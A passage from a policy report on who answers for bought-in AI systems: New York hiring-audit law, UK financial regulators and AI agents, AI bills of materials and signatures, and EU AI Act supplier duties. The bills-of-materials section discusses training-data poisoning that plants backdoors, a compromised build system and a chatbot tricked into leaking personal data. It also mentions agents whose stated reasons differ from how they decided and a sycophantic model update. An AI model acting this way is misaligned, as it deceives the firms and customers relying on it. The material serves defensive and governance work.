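Vendors object to liability on the reasonable ground that employers control much of what determines the outcome. The employer decides which jobs to advertise, where to set the cut-off and whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. In the worked example, employer A might have a ratio of 0.60 because it set a higher cut-off than employer B. Vendors also warn that liability on this scale would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades without collapsing. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a recruiter knows the job being filled, while Workday has more than 10,000 business customers with their own vacancies and settings.

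Employers can object just as reasonably that New York makes them responsible for a system they can't inspect, and small employers have little power to demand data about it. But employers choose the product and benefit from it, and only they know whom they hired.

The two arrangements create different incentives to share evidence. Under Local Law 144, vendors have mainly a commercial incentive to share it, because covered customers cannot lawfully use an unaudited tool. Five of the first 19 audit reports that Groves and colleagues found came from vendors with no duty to produce them. But a vendor can satisfy many customers most cheaply with one pooled audit, which reveals little about any single customer. An employer that expects a bad result has reason to keep the tool outside the law's scope or leave the audit unpublished.

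Liability gives the vendor a stronger reason to check its software for bias across all its customers, since it could have to pay for bias it misses. It would also want customers' data on applicants and outcomes, and might write data-sharing terms into its contracts to get it. A court can also order a vendor to disclose records that the vendor would not give an employer's auditor. However, this happens only after someone has sued, and the records go to the plaintiff's lawyers, often under confidentiality rules. Fear of a lawsuit may also discourage a vendor from recording unfavourable test results or showing them to customers.

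Contracts can weaken these incentives further. Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers that determine who ultimately pays for a legal claim, which Chang regards as the normal way to divide the risk. But a vendor that can pass the whole cost to employers has less reason to test its product, and an indemnity does not by itself give the employer any data.

Both arrangements also depend on how much influence the software has. New York's law covers a tool only if its output outweighs other criteria, and Chang would hold a vendor liable for recommendations only if recruiters almost always followed them. Employers and vendors therefore both have reason to say that people make the decisions. A record of how often recruiters overrule the software would help test that claim in either kind of case. Neither arrangement covers companies far up the supply chain. Chang would exempt a developer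 that merely publishes a model that an employer runs itself, and a labelling firm is even further from the hiring decision.

Groves and colleagues recommend that vendors and employers share responsibility for audits, and that all audits be kept in one public collection. One of their interviewees suggested requiring vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. In the worked example, employer A's ratio of 0.60 would then appear beside employer B's 0.94. A city would struggle to impose this requirement on vendors based elsewhere, but a state or national law could do so, and the EU AI Act already places duties on both providers and deployers of recruitment systems. Employers with very few applicants would still need pooled figures, preferably shown with their own numbers and a warning about how much chance could have affected those numbers.

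## British financial firms that buy AI models and agents

British banks and insurers, like employers in New York, are responsible for the AI systems they use, even though other companies often built them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. The latest report, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. The table compares its main figures, as given in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), with those from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

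| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of highly material AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |

A highly material system is one that matters a great deal to the firm. In 2024 firms rated their own systems, considering such things as how many customers a model affected, how much it informed business decisions and what it could do to the firm's solvency. In 2026 third parties supplied 39% of all systems but 53% of the highly material ones. In-house systems made up the other 61% and 47%, so the relative likelihood that a bought-in system was highly material was

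(53 / 39) / (47 / 61) ≈ 1.8

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 1.1, so bought-in systems were only slightly more likely than in-house ones to be highly material. Two years later, they were nearly twice as likely.

Some of this change may come from the sample. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between the surveys, and participation was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes. Small firms are less able to build their own systems, so if more of them replied in 2026, the bought-in share could have risen even if no firm had switched from building to buying.

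In 2024 the survey asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud computing, models and data, and counted how often each supplier was named. The figures need careful reading because a supplier that ran a bank's payments counted the same as one that ran a chatbot for its staff. By this measure, the three largest model suppliers had 44% of the market in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

Firms know little about the AI systems they buy, considering how important those systems are. In 2026 only 24% said they had a deep understanding of third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some firms evidently gave both answers, since the figures total more than 100%. In 2024, when the question also covered in-house systems, 34% of firms claimed a complete understanding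 of the AI they used and 46% only a partial one, largely because of third-party models. The figures for both years are self-reported, and few managers have a reason to understate their firm's knowledge.

A supplier's assurance may also fail to apply to the buyer, as Epic's figures for its sepsis model did at many hospitals.

### Who answers for a bought-in system

As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains, firms are responsible for achieving the outcomes set by the FCA's principles, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes certain staff personally responsible too. Firms must report breaches of the senior managers' conduct rules to the FCA, which can impose penalties. If a lender treated customers unfairly because of a model it had bought, the FCA would turn first to the lender and the manager in charge, rather than to the company that built the model.

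Banks must also manage the risk that a model is wrong. The Bank of England issued principles for this in 2023. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. Regulators have discussed with banks how to apply them to AI, covering explainability, monitoring and independent validation, in which people who did not develop a model check it.

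A bank can do part of this validation without the supplier's help. It can run a credit-scoring model on old applications and compare the scores with who repaid. But it has repayment records only for people it lent to, so it cannot count the creditworthy applicants it once refused whom the model would also refuse. It also cannot see the supplier's training data, where a fault may have begun. The principles were written for banks, so an insurer or fund manager buying the same model does not have to follow them.

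Responsibility is also less absolute than it sounds. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies are often lenient towards firms that followed it. Much of what they ask for is good governance, which can reduce risk but not remove it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, whose lead author is the law professor Chris Reed, concludes that the standard is closer to due diligence, somewhat stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. A manager who followed a sound process might therefore escape a serious penalty even though customers were harmed. This seems fair to the manager, but it makes it important for the process to produce evidence about the system itself, not just collect suppliers' certificates.

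The surveys suggest that many firms' processes are incomplete. In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most named three or more people or bodies as accountable for their use of AI. In 2026, 94% of firms that completed the full survey had a policy, set of principles or standard for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews or tests for data leaks. Unlike writing a policy, monitoring often requires a supplier's cooperation.

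Firms can try to get that cooperation through contracts, and the FCA's outsourcing rules strengthen their position. A firm that outsources an important function must ensure that the supplier discloses any development that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues note that these rules led technology suppliers to offer special terms to financial customers. A similar disclosure clause for an AI model could have required advance warning of an update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. But the rules don't settle what counts as material, and OpenAI expected that update's effects to be subtle.

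Suppliers have reason to resist making promises about a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* cites a global survey that found significant unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, although the established rule is that liability rests with the firm. Under that rule, the firm answers to the regulator, but an overseas developer is not obliged to send a British firm its test reports.

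### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Regulators can now oversee a few suppliers directly instead of working through their customers. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and take part in incident exercises. Regulators also review it annually.

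The Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, all major cloud suppliers, in July 2026, and oversight began on 13 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. In November the Treasury added the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA oversee them jointly.

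The July designations apply to regional operating companies, such as Google Cloud EMEA and Microsoft Ireland Operations, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. A bank that uses another developer's model through one of these clouds depends on both companies, but designating the cloud company does not bring the developer under oversight. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once their models are entrenched in British finance.

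Regulators care about shared suppliers because one fault can affect many banks at once. Suppose 20 banks each use an AI system that has a 5% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least ten banks have one in the same year is about one in 90 million. If all 20 systems use the same model and the fault lies in that model, the chance is 5%. Each bank faces a 5% risk either way, so no bank could tell the two cases apart by testing its own system. Only someone who knows which banks use which models could tell them apart.

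However, the regime is mainly meant to keep services running. A supplier could pass its resilience exercises even if its model ran without interruption but recommended the wrong loans. Designation also leaves firms responsible for their own due diligence, risk management and contingency plans. A bank using Microsoft's cloud still has to find out whether the model it runs there works on its customers.

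Supervising the most important suppliers is also politically difficult, because they are American and their government may object to foreign supervision. British regulators plan to cooperate with suppliers' home regulators, which will work best where those regulators impose similar rules. Reed and colleagues think finance can manage this better than most sectors because its regulators already coordinate internationally. They worry more about areas such as online content, where countries disagree on what the rules should be.

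### Agents that choose their own tools

An AI agent uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal, which may include making payments or passing part of the job to other agents. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents, and most of these firms kept them under close control. Another 14% planned to deploy agents within a year.

| What the agent may do | Share of firms |
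|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The bottom row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes within the next year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

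Reed and colleagues argue that agents undermine an assumption on which financial regulation depends. Regulators hold a firm responsible because they expect its staff to foresee and control the risks of what they do. With an agent, the firm sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. The companies that trained and adapted the agent have much of the knowledge of how it is likely to choose, and much of the ability to change this. But they do not know exactly how the firm will use it, so nobody in the chain has both knowledge and control.

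An agent is also harder to predict than an employee. It may mistake a correlation for a cause, or accept risks that the firm would refuse. Its explanation of a decision can be plausible but have little to do with how it reached that decision. Its behaviour may drift as it accumulates interactions, so test results from its first week can go out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to settle claims from customers who say a fraudster tricked them into sending money. The bank tells it to settle each claim fairly within five days. The agent decides which records to read and can consult another company's fraud-scoring service. After several months, the bank finds that the agent is rejecting far too many claims from people who bank by telephone.

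Any of the three reasons that Reed and colleagues give for risks going unnoticed at the end of a chain could be the cause here. The integrator may have known from its tests that the agent gave too little weight to call transcripts, but kept the results confidential. The developer may have updated the model without realising that the new version gave more weight to numerical scores. Or the scoring service may return a neutral score when it has no data on a telephone payment, and the agent may treat this as evidence that there was no fraud. In the last case, every component works as its supplier intended, and the fault appears only when they are combined.

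The bank can detect the problem by grouping rejected claims according to how customers made their payments and counting them. To explain it, the bank needs the integrator's tests, the developer's update history and a record of the agent's requests to the scoring service. If the agent can choose among several scoring services, the supply chain may differ between claims. The bank would then have to know which suppliers were involved in each decision before it could ask them for evidence.

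But the bank has more control than the general argument implies. It can cap the refunds an agent may decide, allow only approved tools and send every rejection to a member of staff. Reed and colleagues themselves say that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough and that firms should also set technical limits on what it can do. The survey suggests that most firms do restrict their agents. For now, firms seem to control what agents may do better than they understand how agents work. That could change quickly if firms remove the limits to save on staff.

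Monitoring also puts a firm at a legal disadvantage. A firm that monitors its agents closely will record more faults, and each record could later be evidence that it knew about a problem, while a firm that monitors less can more easily plead ignorance. Employers in New York faced a similar choice over whether to publish unfavourable bias audits. Regulators could counter this disadvantage by treating firms that find and report faults more leniently than firms that never looked for faults.

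### Proposed remedies

According to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026), the FCA published its own study of these problems, the Mills Review, in July 2026, after MPs had criticised regulators. The review looks at the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. Reed and colleagues quote its warning of a gap between what AI decides and the regulator's ability to identify who is really responsible. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) describes the review as a call for tougher rules. Yet the review left open whether a firm could ever defend itself by saying that an agent had acted autonomously, deferring the question to a future reform of liability. Earlier FCA documents had suggested that this defence would probably fail.

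The Mills Review recommends that the FCA build AI agents to supervise firms. These agents would look for patterns across the industry, since a change to a shared model can affect many firms before any of them notices. Regulators would need to know what each agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Reed and colleagues likewise want human supervisors to have access to logs, test results and documentation while a system is running, and perhaps the power to suspend it. This would help with the fraud claims, because supervisors could see the neutral scores in a log of the agent's requests to the scoring service. They still would not see the integrator's confidential tests, and they would also need assurance of their own agents.

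Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on what information firms should obtain from suppliers. Guidance would not bind the suppliers, but they would find it harder to refuse a standard request that every bank was making. This looks like the easiest of their proposals to carry out, and small firms would gain most because they have the least expertise in what to ask for. A group of regulators and financial companies has already produced something similar for security. Its Shared Responsibility Model, which Breeden describes, sets out a baseline for managing these risks between AI suppliers and financial firms. An equivalent for accuracy and fairness could specify who tests for what, and which results the supplier must hand over.

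Reed and colleagues also argue that regulators may lack the expertise to identify system-wide risks from the information they collect. The necessary experts may work mostly for the major AI companies, so regulation might require those companies to do the analysis. Microsoft, one of the designated suppliers, funded the research, although Reed and colleagues take sole responsibility for their views. Their broader argument would mean more duties for companies like Microsoft, so it hardly favours the funder. But leaving the analysis to suppliers would let them judge risks that they create and profit from, so regulators would need some way to check their work.

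Where the rules demand something vague, such as reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Experienced claims handlers could review the agent's fraud decisions as they would a colleague's. The test is familiar and workable, and it would leave firms with roughly the risks they already accept from employees.

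Comparing an agent's average error rate with that of human staff does not account for repeated mistakes. If 100 claims handlers each make occasional errors, those errors mostly differ and affect different kinds of customer. An agent with the same average error rate may make the same error every time a certain kind of customer appears, at every bank that uses it. A comparison with human performance would therefore have to cover groups of customers as well as the average, and a regulator would have to look across banks.

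### Whether the existing rules are enough

In a January 2026 report, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Among other things, it called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Treasury had not yet designated any companies under the critical third parties regime, which had begun more than a year earlier.

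Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter in April, describing the PRA's rules as flexible and focused on outcomes, and saying that many firms had seen no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. Breeden listed surveys, meetings with firms and joint work with industry, including a group studying dependence on a few model suppliers. On the evidence at the time, financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank said it would act when justified.

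The Bank has a good argument against writing separate rules for each technology. A rule about agents written in 2024 would probably have missed much of what firms use now, while a duty to treat customers fairly applies to any system. But firms' approval of the current rules is weak evidence that the rules protect customers, since firms also benefit from fewer obligations. Even if the rules do not obstruct adoption, firms may be unable to get the evidence they need to comply.

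Events since April support both sides. The July designations met part of the Committee's demand well before its deadline. The Bank agreed that stress tests were useful but offered something less specific. It is analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries on simulations of trading agents that might all buy or sell at once. These may be better ways to learn about a poorly understood risk than a single formal test, but an individual bank cannot yet use them to find out whether it could keep operating if its main model failed.

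The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervision of firms. Lawyers now expect the FCA to take action over failings it found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If they are right, the FCA can evidently enforce standards for AI without new legislation. But failings at so many firms also suggest that general principles had not made clear to many of them what they should do.

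The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that more capable agents and openly available models have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that financial institutions are becoming more interconnected because they rely on the same technologies and suppliers, and that recent incidents have shown how hard agents are to control.

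The existing rules settle who is responsible for a bought-in system, and new legislation on that point would probably add little. The rules are much weaker at getting information to the people responsible. The survey figures on understanding and suppliers' assurances are the best evidence of this weakness, and a stricter duty on senior managers would not by itself change those figures. Regulators have a similar problem with shared suppliers, because they have learned about firms' dependence on these suppliers partly through a voluntary survey held every two years. An agent can switch to a different tool in seconds, so regulators would need a current record of which models and services each firm's systems use.

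## Bills of materials and signed statements for AI components

Financial regulators lack a current record of which models and services each firm's systems use. Software companies already keep a similar record, called a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions, their makers and the dependencies between them. Most programs include code from elsewhere, and that code often includes code from other sources. When researchers find a flaw in a popular component, a company with good records can search them for that component instead of asking every supplier.

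An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, because two products with identical software can behave differently if their models differ. The integrator of the supermarket's hiring tool might record the following.

| Subject | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Release 2.1 of a general-purpose model, with the developer's name |
| Training steps | Fine-tuned by the integrator on old job applications |
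| Datasets | Old applications, version 5, containing personal data; developer's training data unknown |
| Licence | Commercial, with no right to resell the model |
| Known limits | Tested only on CVs in English |

The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. Both originally covered only ordinary software but now have fields for models and datasets. A shared format lets one company's software read another company's list, but it does not settle which fields a supplier should fill in.

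Governments have tried to settle that. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlined the idea. In May 2026 the group, which brings together the seven countries' cyber security agencies, recommended 50 entries in seven categories: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). In July the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces an American list from 2021. It covers AI software and online services as well as ordinary programs, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

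The G7's list of minimum entries is voluntary, so Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, doubt that it can serve as a baseline. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They propose a starting list of 21 fields, 12 on datasets and nine on models. Friedman supports the idea of bills of materials, having promoted them for software inside the American government for years.

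### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting 0.01% of a training set was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Suppose the labelling firm behind the hiring tool discovers that someone altered version 3 of its dataset of preferred answers. It warns the model developer, which searches its records for that version.

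| Developer's model | Link to version 3 | Product that contains the model | Who needs a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 2.0 | None; trained on version 2 | Translation service | Nobody |
| Release 2.1 | Trained on it | Hiring tool | Integrator, then the supermarket |
| Small model | Trained to imitate release 2.1 | Phone assistant | App's maker, then its customers |

The small model never used the dataset but may have copied the backdoor from release 2.1. The developer would miss the small model unless the records included each model's lineage (the models it derives from). The version numbers matter too, because a search for the dataset's name alone would have flagged release 2.0 as well.

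A bill of materials lists a product's components but not its buyers. The developer therefore has to find the integrator in its sales records, and the integrator has to find the supermarket in its own. If the small model was free to download, the developer may have no list of users, in which case it can only publish a warning and rely on others to search their inventories. These searches identify only the products at risk, so the integrator still has to test whether the poisoning changed the tool's rankings. Meanwhile, it could return to release 2.0 if the developer still offers it.

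The LAION-5B case shows what happens without such records. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in this dataset of five billion captioned images, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus recount that nobody could list all those models.

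### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A trace like this depends on each entry referring to the right file and the companies that wrote the entries being honest. Cryptography helps with the first requirement but only partly with the second.

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. If an integrator downloads a model and its hash matches the published one, the integrator has the file that the publisher hashed. But an attacker who replaced the model on the developer's website might have replaced the published hash too.

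A digital signature makes that harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever held the secret key signed that exact file, but not that the file was sound. In early 2026 attackers compromised the system that built LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to models, and published a version that stole users' cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such an attack can produce valid signatures, because the malicious version comes from the genuine build system.

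A model usually consists of several files, such as its weights and settings. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends a single signed list of all their hashes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that the recipient checks the signature on the list, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the listed one. The check fails if any differ. Developers should sign as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter the model before publication, and recipients should ideally check again just before loading it.

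An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or tested a component. A developer might attest that it trained a model on a certain dataset, or that the model achieved a certain test score. SLSA is a specification for signed records of how software was built and from what inputs. Google (2023) described how to apply it to machine learning.

| | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
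| Hash | The file matches the one that someone hashed earlier | Who made the file |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the file was already compromised |
| Attestation | A particular party made this statement, and nobody has altered it | Whether the statement is true or relevant |

CoSAI leaves recipients to decide whose statements to trust, and to stop trusting anyone who makes a false one. This works best when someone eventually discovers the falsehood. An accurate attestation can also mislead. For example, Epic's published range for its sepsis model would have been misleading even with a valid signature.

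### The scale of the software and four obstacles

Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software an AI system can depend on. They listed the jobs involved in collecting data, training a model and running it, and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented its use in a working system. They then combined the remaining 48 projects into one reference stack.

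The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the other packages another 309 million, so a company that chooses these projects also takes on nearly four times as much code that it did not choose.

Nobody could keep track of 11,508 packages by hand, but these figures do not describe a typical product. A company that rents a hosted model runs little of this software itself, although its supplier may run much of it. The count also leaves out some dependencies, including indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

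Cesarano and Monperrus then describe four obstacles to managing such a chain. They give reasoning and examples for these but do not measure how often each occurs.

A component is verifiable if an outsider can check that it is what its maker claims. With some ordinary software, an expert can rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes, and any difference reveals tampering. This fails for trained models because small variations in the calculations accumulate, so two honest training runs produce different weights. A different hash is therefore not evidence that an attacker planted a backdoor during training. Researchers have suggested using hashes for the repeatable steps, such as data cleaning, and relying on attestations only for the training itself.

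Versioning means recording a working combination of components so that it can be restored later. Suppose the hiring tool looks up job requirements in a search index that an older model built. If the integrator replaces that model but keeps the index, the tool may retrieve the wrong requirements without any error, because no record links the two. In ordinary software, programmers prevent this with a lockfile, which lists the exact versions that belong together. An integrator could write a lockfile for its own components, but could not use it to restore a hosted model that the developer has changed or withdrawn.

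Observability means noticing that a system's behaviour has changed and finding out which component caused the change. An integrator might rebuild an index, tighten a filter and edit a prompt within a fortnight. If the answers then get worse, a dashboard that tracks only speed and error messages will look normal. Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every answer with the versions of the components that produced it, so that staff can compare answers from before and after each change.

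Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything later made from it. Traceability failed with LAION-5B. Developers can merge several models into one that inherits from all of them, but SLSA and similar systems assume a simpler history. A bill of materials for each model is also not enough unless the bills refer to one another. The poisoned dataset could be traced only because every company had recorded its links and used the same names and version numbers.

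### Who should control which risks

An inventory can show that a product is affected without establishing who has to fix it. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) matches threats to controls for data, models, applications and infrastructure. For example, it recommends records of origin and limits on access to counter poisoned data, and signatures to detect altered weights. However, its advice is for executives, security staff and engineers within one organisation, so it does not divide the work between companies.

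CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) does so by defining eight roles, some of which one company may combine.

| Role | Some of its responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Data provider | Check data quality, track origins and protect privacy |
| Model provider | Train securely, test the model, document it and disclose vulnerabilities |
| Platform provider | Secure the computers and report incidents |
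| Model-serving company | Check that the model is intact and run it in isolation |
| Agent framework provider | Isolate agents and control how they use tools |
| Application developer | Filter inputs and outputs, and control users' access |
| Governance staff | Set acceptable levels of risk and plan for incidents |
| Users | Follow the rules for use and report problems |

The central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI applies it to a customer-service chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal details from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation meant to limit the damage, and the application developer for the controls meant to keep the chatbot from reaching the details. The deployer is accountable for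 classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access. After an incident, investigators can therefore ask each party about its own controls.

The principle is harder to apply when a fault comes from how components interact. In the bank's fraud-claims example, the scoring service returned a neutral score for telephone payments and the agent misread it, although both worked as their suppliers intended. The framework makes the application developer accountable for the application's design, so the developer would probably be responsible for this fault, but it might not know how the scoring service handles missing data. CoSAI also departs from its own principle for the most autonomous agents, where the application developer and the agent framework provider share responsibility for the agent's behaviour. The framework is not binding, so a deployer that wants this division of work has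 to write it into its contracts.

### What organisations can trace in practice

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, gives some evidence of how far organisations are from keeping such records. Before a workshop in September 2025, Plexal and the centre surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, Lloyds Banking Group and the defence company BAE Systems. Of the respondents, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% reported changing vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

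With 18 respondents, those percentages represent about 14 and five people, too few to support an estimate for British organisations in general. But most participants came from technology, security, government or finance, where records are probably better than elsewhere. If they cannot see the whole supply chain, organisations in other sectors, such as supermarkets, are unlikely to see it either.

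The report also identifies common gaps in visibility. An organisation that uses a hosted model sees little of its training data or infrastructure. Outsourced labelling can hide where data came from, and automatic updates can bring in unreviewed code. Some employees use AI tools without their employer's approval, and no inventory will include these tools unless someone looks for them. The report recommends AI bills of materials and continuous monitoring to guard against poisoned data and models.

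### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a complete inventory does not show that a system behaves safely. The hiring tool's record could have named the labelling firm, the dataset and the model, all with valid signatures, while the tool kept rejecting women who had taken career breaks. Friedman and Leiserson accept this but defend the inventory as a way to respond quickly when a component turns out to be faulty. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group likewise says that an inventory needs to be used alongside tools that scan for vulnerabilities. An inventory can also help indirectly with checking behaviour, because if the model version it lists differs from the one in a test report, the integrator knows to repeat the test.

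This reply is weaker for agents, which may choose a new tool or start another agent during a task. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a list of components cannot show what an agent is doing at a given moment. A log of the services the agent used would have to supplement the list.

An integrator using a hosted model never receives the weights, so it cannot calculate their hash or check which version answered a request. Under the G7's guidance, whoever compiles the record should mark the hash as unknown in such cases. The developer could attest to the version it is running, but the integrator would have to trust that statement. Cesarano and Monperrus see a partial solution in contracts that fix a version and tie it to a cryptographic record. Such contracts would at least give the integrator grounds for complaint if the developer changed the model.

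Developers also have commercial reasons to leave fields empty. Many of the largest treat their training data and models' lineage as trade secrets, so these entries will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have suppliers mark the empty ones as "known unknowns", so that buyers can see the gaps and account for them.

A supplier can also answer a narrow question without revealing everything. A European company worried about privacy might ask a supplier to attest that all the training data came from places with data protection law, without asking for the list of sources. Similarly, the US defence authorisation act for the 2023 fiscal year will require government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three Chinese companies. However, the buyer cannot see the records behind such a statement. Friedman and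 Leiserson suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would discourage lying, if the requirement is clear enough for someone to prove a breach.

Cost is a further concern, especially while companies disagree about what a bill should contain. If every customer demanded a different list, suppliers would have to prepare the same information many times. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want to phase the requirement in. Contracts would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and use it to assess newly discovered risks, much as payment card industry rules already do for software. Meanwhile, companies, researchers and officials would agree on a common minimum. Their model legislation allows 540 days to set this minimum and another 180 to start writing it into government contracts, about two years in all.

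The internal stage would help a supplier find a poisoned dataset in its own products, but customers would still have to ask each supplier whether it was affected. Marking fields as unknown helps a buyer who can choose a more open supplier, but if every leading developer withholds the same information, a small integrator can only accept the gap or use a less capable model. A government that buys AI for many departments has more power to demand the information, which is why Friedman and Leiserson emphasize public procurement.

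## The EU AI Act's duties to share information between suppliers and providers

Companies can mostly choose whether to keep a bill of materials for their AI systems, and customers who want one have to negotiate for it. But the EU AI Act requires some suppliers to give information to the companies that build on their products. Article 53 sets out what developers of general-purpose models must tell integrators, and Article 25 covers suppliers to high-risk systems.

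A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law requires an outside check of that product. The second is to have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes software that ranks job applicants. If the supermarket with the hiring tool recruited staff in the EU, the Act would divide the main duties as follows.

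| Role under the Act | Company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer of the general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| System provider | Integrator | Manage risks, check data, write technical documentation, show that the tool is accurate and complete a conformity assessment |
| Deployer | Supermarket | Follow the provider's instructions, and oversee and monitor the tool |

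A conformity assessment is a formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The integrator would do this check itself, since biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require an outside assessor. The table omits the cloud host and the labelling firm because the Act applies to them, if at all, only as suppliers to someone else.

### How a customer can become the provider

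These roles can change after a sale. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- gives a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

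In the simplest case, the supermarket would become the provider if it offered the hiring tool to its franchisees under its own brand. A contract could still leave the compliance work with the integrator.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, though general EU guidance on product rules lets a company reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

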